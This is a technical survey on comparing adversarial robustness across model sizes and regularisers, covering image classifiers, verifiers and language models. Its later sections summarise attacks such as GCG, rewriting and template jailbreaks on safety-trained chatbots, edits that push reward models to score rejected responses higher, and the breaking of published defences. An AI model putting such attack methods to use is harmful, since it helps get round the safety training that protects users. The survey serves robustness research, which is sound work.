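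WRN-94-16 shows the opposite relation between size and robustness because it had a much larger compute budget and trained on 500 million images. Under the law, more parameters always lower the loss if the amount of data is fixed. If compute is fixed, they lower it only up to the best size for the budget. Studies that train every size for the same number of epochs on the same images, such as the grid by Gowal and colleagues, give larger networks more compute, so they test only the claim about fixed data.

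Someone who will run a network many times may prefer one smaller than the best size because each run takes less compute. According to the law, a network half the best size reaches the same loss with about 10% more training compute, which means about 2.2 times as many images.

The law predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect synthetic images, and that approaching this level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. The three fitting methods already disagree at 10²⁵ operations, where the predicted losses for one generator range from 0.50 to 0.63.

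The exponent of 0.01 that Debenedetti and colleagues found implies smaller gains than these, probably because they used at most a million synthetic images. Much of their extra compute therefore went into repeating the same images or into stronger training attacks. The amount of data, D in the law, hardly grew, so the loss due to limited data would have remained.

### Attacked images that people misread

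A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the fitted curve, or some attacked images may no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified the attacked versions. The three people then classified the clean originals, and their average accuracy was about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions.

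An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for instance because the attack had made a horse look like a deer. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

If people had classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, and the people were members of the research team. The 79.49% figure is also somewhat generous, because they looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong.

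The result undermines the assumption that no change within the standard budget of 8/255 alters what a picture shows. It may also affect comparisons between small and large networks. Earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks computed on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If larger networks are more robust, attacks on them may produce more invalid images, each of which counts as a failure. Adversarial accuracy would then understate the benefit of size, and a stronger attack would make this worse. Testing this would require people to judge images produced by attacks on both small and large networks.

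### What changes along with size

As with regularisers, even a perfect attack could not show whether size, data or training made a network more robust. Gowal and colleagues varied several other choices on the smallest network in their grid, and the effects were often as large as that of size. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies, in per cent, under their strong attacks:

| Choice | Values tried | CIFAR-10 alone | With extra images |
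|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and width | 12 sizes | 50.80 to 53.24 | 58.41 to 61.14 |
| Training length | 50 to 800 epochs | 47.25 to 50.80 | 53.20 to 58.41 |
| Batch size | 128 to 1,024 | 50.60 to 51.68 | 56.71 to 58.41 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 3 schedules | 47.49 to 50.80 | 56.56 to 58.41 |
| Weight averaging | none and 9 rates | 50.46 to 52.31 | 57.16 to 59.14 |

Training without weight decay reduced accuracy by another 5.06 points on CIFAR-10 alone. Few researchers would choose the worst values in the table, but much smaller errors can bias a comparison of model sizes. In the same setting, using a batch size of 512 instead of 128 added 0.88 points, about a third of the gain from the largest network in the grid.

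Using the same settings for every network size favours the size they were tuned on when the best settings depend on size. Wu and colleagues found that the best β rose with width. The best learning-rate schedule may also change with size. Gowal and colleagues found that lowering the rate in steps was clearly better than a smooth cosine schedule for WRN-28-10, but the cosine schedule was 0.24 points better for WRN-70-16 with extra images and weight averaging. Training length is probably a problem too, because both too few and too many epochs reduced robustness, and a larger network may start robust overfitting at a different time.

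Memory limits can change the training settings without anyone intending it. A large network may fit on the available hardware only with smaller batches, and a researcher may train it for fewer epochs or with fewer attack steps because it needs more compute. Reducing the training attack from ten steps to four lowered WRN-28-10's score by about three points, more than the gain from size.

Some of the relevant differences may not appear in a paper. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published WRN-70-16 with a reported accuracy of 63.58% under AutoAttack. They followed the description and the released code, checked their work carefully, and got 59.92%. The 3.66-point gap is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest networks in the grid, so comparing networks of different sizes from different research groups is risky.

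### Reading the leaderboard

The front page of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists networks from many groups, all scored with AutoAttack. Using the same attack makes the scores more comparable, but the networks differ in more than size. Between 2017 and 2023, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71%. The leading networks became much larger over that period, but researchers also adopted extra data, weight averaging and better training settings. The groups that had the resources to train the largest networks could usually use all of these as well.

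The two records that Gowal and colleagues set in 2020 show that the association between network size and robustness can be misleading. Without extra images, they raised the record by 3.46 points, from 53.74% with a WRN-34-20 to 57.20% with a WRN-70-16. Only 0.34 of those points came from the larger network, since their own WRN-34-20 reached 56.86%. With extra images, they raised the record by 6.35 points, of which 3.08 came from the larger network, according to their comparison of sizes.

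Data can also make up for size. *Initial Query*, a page on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard. In it, an 18-layer residual network trained with 100 million synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 58.50%. A much larger network, a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra photographs, has 59.53%. A plot of robust accuracy against size would not show this difference in training data.

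The same copy has notes on entries that depart from the standard test. One network used a slightly smaller budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255, and the 18-layer network's score comes from AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. Croce and colleagues accept only certain kinds of network on the leaderboard and exclude classifiers whose gradients with respect to the image are zero. They also invite researchers to design attacks against particular entries, especially where AutoAttack flags that its score may be too high. Scores may be more inflated for entries that nobody has attacked in this way.

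## Evidence that uses no attack: verified bounds and theory

Even the best attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A verifier supplies a lower bound by proving, image by image, that no allowed perturbation changes the correct prediction. If V is the share of test images with such a proof, then V ≤ R ≤ A, and the true difference between two networks satisfies

V₁ − A₂ ≤ R₁ − R₂ ≤ A₁ − V₂

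If the left-hand side is positive, the first network is certainly more robust than the second, however poor the attack was.

### How a verifier proves robustness

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express the question of whether an adversarial example exists as a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A solver then either finds an image within the budget on which a wrong logit exceeds the correct one, or proves that none exists.

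A network's linear layers fit this format directly, but its ReLUs need an extra variable. Suppose a ReLU has input v, which can range from l < 0 to h > 0 within the budget. Its output y must satisfy

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ v − l(1 − a), y ≤ h·a, with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 1, these constraints force y = v, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the budget needs no such variable. Every other ReLU is unstable and can double the number of cases to check, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues set a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, so some images have neither a proof nor an adversarial example.

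### Checking the repaired attack

Lee and Chandrakasan compared standard PGD and their repaired PGD with verified lower bounds on four networks. For three of them they used the bounds that Tjeng and colleagues had published. The same publication gives the share of images for which the solver found adversarial examples, so it limits true robust accuracy from above as well. The results, in per cent, were:

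| Network and L-infinity budget | True robust accuracy | PGD | Repaired PGD | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, 0.4 | 52.40 | 54.96 | 54.09 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, large, 0.3 | 75.81 to 75.88 | 78.96 | 77.35 | 1.47 to 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, small, 2/255 | 49.80 to 50.16 | 51.76 | 51.18 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 22.40 to 22.71 | 23.49 | 22.86 | 0.15 to 0.46 |

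For the residual network, the verified bound is 22.40%, so standard PGD overestimated robustness by at most 1.09 points and repaired PGD by at most 0.46. Of those 0.46 points, 0.15 are images with adversarial examples that the repaired attack missed. The other 0.31 are images on which the solver ran out of time, so they may or may not be robust. The repairs therefore removed between 58% and 81% of the standard attack's overestimate.

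On the small MNIST network, the solver reached a definite result for every image, so the attack's failures account for the whole remaining gap of 1.69 points. Lee and Chandrakasan acknowledge that attacks may fail for reasons beyond the three they identify, or that better fixes for those three may exist.

Tjeng and colleagues found larger errors with their own PGD attack. They computed the exact robust accuracy of four networks that share the small MNIST architecture but were trained for different budgets. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.27 points at a budget of 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. It failed most often on images whose nearest adversarial example was only just inside the budget. A regulariser that moved adversarial examples from well inside the budget to just inside it would therefore raise accuracy under PGD without changing true robust accuracy, even if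 the loss never came close to zero.

These four networks do not represent the disputed ones well. The CIFAR-10 residual network classifies only 27.07% of clean images correctly. Its training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst loss, which makes a network behave almost linearly around each image. On average, only 1,906 of its 107,496 ReLUs (1.8%) could switch within the budget. In Lee and Chandrakasan's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a single FGSM step of the same size switched 7.73%. PGD's optimisation problem is easy on the provable network, so an error of about one point there does not imply a similarly small error on wide, unregularised networks, where the repair for zero loss alone removed up to 19.62 points.

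### How a certificate can favour one network

A lower bound can mislead a comparison just as an attack can. Let U be the share of images that are robust but have no proof. Then V = R − U, and

V₁ − V₂ = (R₁ − R₂) − (U₁ − U₂)

A regulariser that makes proofs easier lowers U and so raises V, whether or not it raises R.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, aimed to make robustness easier to prove. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, their verifier proved robustness for 19.00% of images on an adversarially trained network. The share rose to 82.17% when they added an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, and to 89.13% when they also removed the smallest weights. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%. The 19.00% figure comes from only 100 images, though the verifier had an hour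 for each instead of two minutes. Much of the 63-point gain from the L1 penalty probably came from proofs that the verifier could now finish, rather than from greater robustness, because the average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 22.

Tjeng and colleagues saw the same effect when they pruned a provably trained MNIST network without retraining it. Setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero raised verified accuracy from 69.19% to 81.74%. The upper bound on robust accuracy fell from 85.64% to 84.97% because the solver found more adversarial examples. But the solver also timed out on far fewer images, so the fall may not reflect a loss of robustness. Given these bounds, true robust accuracy could have changed by anything from a loss of 3.90 points to a gain of 15.78.

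The bias is most extreme between training methods. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared methods that train networks for verification with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD-trained network kept 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the ten images tested, with 1,000 seconds for each. A network trained for verification had 35.48% accuracy under attack and 35.28% verified accuracy. The two networks were about equally robust to the attacks, and the PGD-trained network was far more accurate on clean images, at 78.71% against 48.51%.

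### Width and depth in certified training

Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with an upper bound on the worst loss. Most current methods compute the bound by interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. If a layer's inputs lie in a box with centre c and half-width δ, a linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns it into a box with

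centre Wc + b and half-width |W|δ

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The method is fast but forgets how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1, IBP gives a range from −2 to 2.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out how this looseness depends on size. They define tightness as the width of the exact output range divided by the width that IBP computes. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and d hidden units, the exact range involves d terms of random sign that largely cancel, so it grows like √d. IBP adds up their absolute values, which grow like d. For large d, the tightness is approximately

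√( π / (2d) )

or 0.056 for 500 units, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. Before training, then, a larger network gets a looser certificate for reasons unrelated to robustness.

IBP training counteracts this by pushing the weights towards values for which the bounds are nearly exact. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, tightness was 0.977 after IBP training and 0.007 after PGD training. IBP training severely constrains the weights, and clean accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 69.3% after PGD training.

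Mao, Müller and colleagues then doubled the width of the seven-layer convolutional network that is standard in this field. They also tested IBP-R, which uses the interval bounds only as a regulariser, and SABR, which applies them to a small box around a perturbation that PGD has found. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Data and budget | Method | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
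| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 |

The paper reports an improvement in every setting, but IBP at 8/255 got slightly worse. The other gains are consistent but small. On MNIST, quadrupling the width added 0.09 to 0.47 points.

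With IBP training on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that IBP could certify rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell, while greater width kept raising it by smaller and smaller amounts. In adversarial training, by contrast, Gowal and colleagues found that depth helped more than width. The most likely reason for the difference is that IBP's bounds loosen much faster with depth than with width, so training has to constrain a deep network more tightly to certify anything. The result is useful for anyone who uses IBP, but it doesn't show that deep networks are less robust. Certificates that multiply the Lipschitz constants of successive layers have a similar weakness, since the product ignores any cancellation between layers.

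Tuning matters at least as much as width here. *CTBENCH* reports results for older methods on the standard seven-layer network, after correcting batch normalisation errors and searching for better training settings. On CIFAR-10, SABR reached 63.61% at 2/255 and 35.34% at 8/255, above both of the double-width SABR networks in the table. Retuning also reduced the lead of newer methods over plain IBP. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the lead of the best published result fell from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newest method's lead fell only from 10.39 points to 8.42, so that advance is mostly real.

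### The law of robustness

Theory can avoid both attacks and certificates by asking what a network of a given size could do at best. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting it. With n training examples of d numbers each, about n parameters are enough to fit the labels. To fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as the data grow, a model needs about n·d. In general, a model with p parameters that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant K of at least the order of

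√( n·d / p )

The proof rests on three main assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit that noise. The weights must not be astronomically large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data in many dimensions has this property.

The proof is a counting argument. Because of isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant K is nearly constant, so the probability that it matches the noise in n labels is at most about exp(−n·d/K²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least on the order of n·d/K², and rearranging this gives the bound above.

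From the narrowest to the widest of Lee and Chandrakasan's CIFAR-10 networks, p rises from about 137,000 to 34.6 million, so the lower bound on K falls by a factor of about 16. The wide network isn't necessarily 16 times smoother, because the law only limits how smooth a network can be, and training may not find the smoother solution that a larger network allows. A smaller K brings robustness only if the margins don't shrink with it, and K describes the steepest point anywhere, which may be far from any real image. The law is therefore compatible with either the tiny advantage for width that remained under the repaired attack or a large one. It also doesn't apply to the many adversarially trained networks that don't fit their training data closely.

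The factor of d depends on the assumption that the inputs are isoperimetric. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for general data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the 2022 paper's bounds, which covers any data of limited range, is of order n^(1/d). For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound hardly restricts a network of any size. *Does Order Matter* also cites a recent extension of the original law from squared error to the losses that classifiers use, which removes one obstacle to applying it to image networks. It is still an open question whether photographs are close enough to isoperimetric for the original law to apply.

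### Models in which more parameters hurt

By contrast, *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) shows that a large excess of parameters can increase the error under attack after adversarial training in random-features regression. This model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights during training. The paper derives an exact formula for the error as the numbers of examples, inputs and parameters grow in proportion.

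Hassani and Javanmard calculate what one training method does with a large model, so their result does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke, who show what small models cannot do. It disproves any claim that extra parameters always help, but it may not carry over to ordinary networks, which can adapt their first layer to the attack.

Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of linear models in which extra parameters can make a model either more robust or more brittle. A linear classifier computes the score w·x, which an attacker can change by up to ε‖w‖₂ with an L2 budget and ε‖w‖₁ with an L-infinity budget. For example, if all d inputs are equally informative and each has weight 1/d, adding inputs leaves the useful part of the score unchanged. It lowers ‖w‖₂, which is 1/√d, but ‖w‖₁ stays at 1, so the larger model is more robust in L2 and equally robust in L-infinity. If the added inputs are pure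 noise and training still gives them small weights, both norms grow and the larger model is less robust under either budget.

In a linear model, however, each new parameter comes with a new input for the attacker to change. Widening an image classifier adds parameters but no pixels, so the linear results cannot show whether width helps there.

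## Model size and robustness in language models

An attack on an image can change every pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only swap, add or delete them. The gradient roughly indicates which swaps would help, but it is only accurate for tiny changes and every swap is a large one, so the attack has to try candidates and keep those that work. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁴ ways to fill ten positions. Any search covers a tiny fraction of these, so a failed attack on text is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run.

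Text also has no agreed norm for the size of a change, so researchers limit the number of altered tokens instead. They limit the number of search steps too, which can bias comparisons between models of different sizes. If larger models take longer to attack, a short attack makes them look more robust, an advantage that a longer attack might remove. Five-step PGD made excessive weight decay look useful in the same way.

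Most of the studies below report attack success rates, which a weak attack makes too low, just as it makes adversarial accuracy too high.

### Size without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the main controlled study. It used two families of language models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same text and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion to classifiers. The models from Qwen2.5, a more capable family, had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

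They trained the Pythia models on six classification tasks and the Qwen2.5 models on four of them. The four shared tasks are recognising spam, telling whether a film review is positive, and two that use people's judgements of how helpful or harmless a chatbot's replies are. Only Pythia was trained on the other two, which are checking whether two passwords match and picking the longer of two words. In a seventh test, Qwen2.5 chatbots had to refuse harmful requests.

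Three attacks added tokens to the input. One chose them at random, GCG used gradients to shortlist token swaps, and BEAST built the added text one token at a time without gradients.

The design avoids several problems that affected the image studies. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. They also adjusted the attack's strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, which prevents a floor effect. Zero loss is unlikely to distort the results because GCG, in this study, lowers the loss for a target label, which was one of the fixes that worked on image classifiers.

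Model size had no consistent effect on robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Size made no visible difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia.

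Robustness rose steadily with size only in the chatbots that had to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training that these models had already received. Before any attack, the smallest chatbot refused only about 56% of the requests and the largest about 98%. Robustness was measured only on the requests that each model first refused, which probably gave the smallest one an easier test, so the benefit of size may be larger than measured. But this trend comes from a single model family, and it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of any other changes the developers made between models.

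### Attack compute as an axis of comparison

A single success rate is one point on a curve of success rate against number of attack steps. Suppose an attack fools half the inputs after 10 steps on a small model and after 20 on a large one, and nearly all inputs after 200 steps on both. A test would show a large advantage for size if it stopped at 15 steps, but none if it stopped at 200. The whole curve shows that the attack needs twice as many steps to fool half the inputs on the large model. It also shows whether success was still rising when the attack stopped, in which case the final rate depends as much on when the researcher stopped the attack as on the model.

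The unit of compute matters as well. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations. Computing gradients takes about twice as many again, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND. An attack that runs the model k times therefore costs, as a fraction of the compute used to train the model,

2NLk / 6ND = kL / 3D

Attacking the largest Pythia classifier takes about 1,500 times as many operations as attacking the smallest, even if both attacks run for the same number of steps. Training compute also scales with the number of parameters, so dividing attack compute by training compute cancels the number of parameters. The resulting fraction is higher for the larger model only if attacking it takes more steps.

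Howe and colleagues plotted their results as this fraction, after manually correcting the Pythia figures for an error in the code that counted operations. Attack success rose smoothly with attack compute at every model size. Even measured this way, larger models were usually harder to attack, though not for every combination of family, task and attack. Attacking larger Pythia models took more steps than attacking smaller ones, while attacking Qwen2.5 models took a similar number at every size.

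Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use raw operations instead. They attacked Qwen2.5 chatbots of three sizes with GCG, with an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, and with a set of fixed templates. The table shows the success rate after ten steps and the average compute, in trillions of operations, at which success first reached 50%:

| Attack | Measure | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
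|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Success | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| GCG | Compute | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting | Success | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Rewriting | Compute | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Templates | Success | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Templates | Compute | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

GCG needs 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. But the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes up to 14 times as much compute whether or not the model is more robust. The remaining factor of about 1.4 could reflect extra search. The 26-point difference in success after ten steps doesn't depend on the compute per step, but ten steps is a very short attack, and Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128.

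An attacker can also choose the method that works best. If a request counts as resisted only when all three attacks fail, as in AutoAttack, the smallest model resists at most 1% of requests and the largest at most 3%. Increasing model size made one compute-intensive attack less successful but hardly affected the outcome against an attacker who could use all three.

### Size with adversarial training

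Howe and colleagues also trained the classifiers in rounds on inputs that GCG had altered. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it below 5% at every size. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but each round required so much more compute that they used more in total. A large model that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

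Model size mattered more when the test attack differed from the training attack. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, large models kept most of their robustness when the attacker placed the tokens slightly earlier, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model size was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning, although Howe and colleagues ran that compute-intensive test only once. When training used random tokens, small models gained more robustness to GCG than large ones did.

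On the spam task, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. For every Pythia size they studied, doubling the training compute less than doubled the attack compute needed, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. The defender's position improved as models grew, and they suggest that very large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates well beyond the models they tested, and a more efficient attack search would shift the balance back towards the attacker at every model size.

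A study of dense retrieval found a similar contrast between ordinary and adversarial training. A dense retriever turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how well they match the query. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained retrievers with about 0.5 to 82 million parameters and attacked them by replacing important words in documents with synonyms. After ordinary training, the results were too noisy to fit a scaling law. After adversarial training, the loss on attacked documents followed

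loss = (694,000 / N)^1.14 + 0.22

with an R² of 0.908, meaning that the formula accounts for about 91% of the variation. This formula puts the loss at 0.27 for 10 million parameters and 0.22 for 82 million, which is already the floor. Nearly all the predicted benefit of size therefore comes at sizes that are tiny by current standards.

Liu and colleagues fitted the law to a single word-substitution attack and did not vary the attack's compute, so the good fit doesn't show that the attack was equally strong at every size. Their measure also includes ordinary ranking quality, which improved with size even more predictably. The law describes how the ranking of attacked documents improves with retriever size, and part of that improvement may have nothing to do with robustness.

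### Studies in which larger models did no better

Reward models score a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three reward models from one family, which to their knowledge had received no adversarial training. They attacked each model by editing a response that people had rejected, trying to make the model score it above the preferred one. The table gives the success rate within 512 steps, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting a failed attack as 512.

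| Parameters | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

The middle model was the most robust to all three attacks, by both measures. The test used 300 responses to 100 prompts, so the margin of error is about 6 points either way, or somewhat more because responses to the same prompt are related. The smallest and largest models' success rates are too close to rank with that margin, but the middle model's lead under simple edits is far too large for sampling error to explain. Overconfidence is also an unlikely explanation, because multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant doesn't change which edits the search keeps.

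A fourth test inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and checked whether the response's score rose. The score rose in 0.46% of cases for the smallest model, 0.56% for the middle one and 2.01% for the largest. These results are good evidence that larger models aren't always more robust. They don't support 3 billion parameters as the best size, because the tests covered only one model of each size and the largest comes from an earlier version of the underlying language model than the other two.

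Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, drew a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. They altered 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones on the altered questions. The word-level attack reduced the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model from 69% to 52%, but that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only from 59% to 51%.

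However, the attack searched for changes that fooled the larger model and only transferred them to the smaller one, which is usually a weaker test. When Dubrovsky and colleagues attacked the 3-billion model directly, its accuracy fell 17 points to 42%, the same drop as the larger model's. In another version, the search favoured changes that fooled the target and left the other models' answers correct, so much of the result follows from the attack's design. Their attacks also rely on predicted probabilities, so miscalibration could distort the comparison.

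One of the accuracy figures also looks wrong. Qwen2-7B has an accuracy of 52% in one table and 69% in another under the same word-level attack. The 69% matches a run that attacked a different model, so it is probably a copying error. Attacking each model directly with the same search would give a usable comparison.

### More compute per answer

Developers can also give a model more compute each time it answers, without making it larger. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, tested whether this helps vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared three models from the LLaVA family with little or no adversarial training, a moderate amount and a large amount. To increase the compute per answer, they repeated an instruction that told the model to trust a written description over the image. They then counted the PGD steps needed to make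 the model give a chosen wrong answer, up to a limit of 100. The averages over 12 combinations of image and question were:

| Adversarial training | L-infinity budget | No instruction | Once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Moderate | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Little or none | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Moderate | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
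| Extensive | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The extra compute helped most when the model was already robust. At 16/255, no attack on the extensively trained model succeeded within 100 steps. Counting steps is more informative than reporting success alone, since nearly all of these attacks eventually succeed. But an attack that fails at step 100 might succeed at step 150. The step size of 0.1 may also be too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the step size was the same at both budgets, a single step exceeds the smaller budget of 16/255 (about 0.063). An attack that adapts its step size would show how much of the apparent robustness is real.

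A second experiment used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool a different set of models. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy on these images by 9.5 and 11 points for the two LLaVA models with adversarial training and by 6.5 points for the LLaVA model without it. The gain was 5 points for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 0.5 points for a Llama model with 90 billion. McDonald and colleagues count only the first two gains as statistically significant, but they used a strict 1% threshold, and the 6.5-point and 5-point gains would pass the usual 5%. Size alone didn't protect the two large models, which were 13% and 27% accurate without reasoning. Their accuracy can't be compared with the smaller models' because they had to choose from 1,000 possible answers instead of 30.

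### Which lessons carry over from image classifiers

The danger of a short attack carries over most clearly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin attacked a retriever with simple edits before and after adversarial training, using two search budgets. The larger budget allowed 16 times as many candidate texts:

| Retriever | Success, smaller search | Success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
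| Adversarial training | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The apparent benefit of the training fell from 63 points to 22. The training still made the attack much slower, raising the average number of steps from about 63 to 263, again counting failures as 512. Liu and colleagues' scaling law describes similar retrievers, so repeating their experiment with a larger search at every size would be a good test of the law.

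A model can also look robust because the test resembles its training. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model against gradient-guided swaps, which at the strongest setting cut the success rate of such swaps from 95.3% to 42.0%. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 89.7% of the time, down from 99.3%. The ranking of two models can also reverse between attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot with a version that had extra safety training. GCG succeeded 36% of the time on the original and 67% on the safety-trained version, while the rewriting attack succeeded 98% of the time on the original and 75% on the safety-trained version.

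Re-evaluations with stronger attacks have overturned claims about defences for language models. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time by adapting the attack to each one, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those results don't address model size, for which the closest equivalent would be to recompute Howe and colleagues' curves with a stronger search and check whether larger models are still more robust.

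There is much less evidence that zero loss favours large language models than that it favoured wide image classifiers. These studies do not establish whether confidence rises with model size or whether correcting it would change how the models rank. They also can't separate the effects of width and depth, since larger models in a family are usually both wider and deeper. Without verified lower bounds like those for small image classifiers, nobody can tell how much of a large model's remaining robustness is due to attacks failing to find inputs that would work.

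## A fair protocol for comparing models of different size or regularisation

Researchers can avoid most of the errors in published comparisons by making some decisions before training starts and by testing the attack as carefully as they test the networks.

### What to estimate and what to hold fixed

The comparison should estimate R₁ − R₂, the difference in true robust accuracy between two networks, at a stated norm and budget and on stated test images. Attacks measure A₁ − A₂, which also includes the difference in how much they overestimate each network's robust accuracy, so much of the protocol is designed to keep that difference small. A researcher should also report the share of correctly classified clean images that stay correct under attack, to separate resistance to perturbations from clean accuracy. Choosing the main measure in advance prevents the researcher from picking whichever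 one favours the new method.

There are three ways to make the comparison, and they can give different answers:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | All other training settings | The effect of changing only the size or the regulariser | The recipe may suit one network better |
| Equal tuning | The number of settings tried for each network | How robust each network is at its best | Large networks take much more compute to tune |
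| Fixed compute | The total number of training operations | Which network to train on a given budget | The answer depends on the budget |

Chen and colleagues compared networks of different widths under a fixed training recipe, which isolates the effect of width for that recipe. But Wu and colleagues found that the best TRADES penalty rises with width, so a fixed penalty can hide a wide network's advantage. Giving each network the same number of tuning trials removes this bias. When the comparison is between a new regulariser and a baseline, the baseline needs as many trials as the new method, including trials of the baseline's weight decay and stopping point. Otherwise the regulariser's measured benefit includes the effect of extra tuning.

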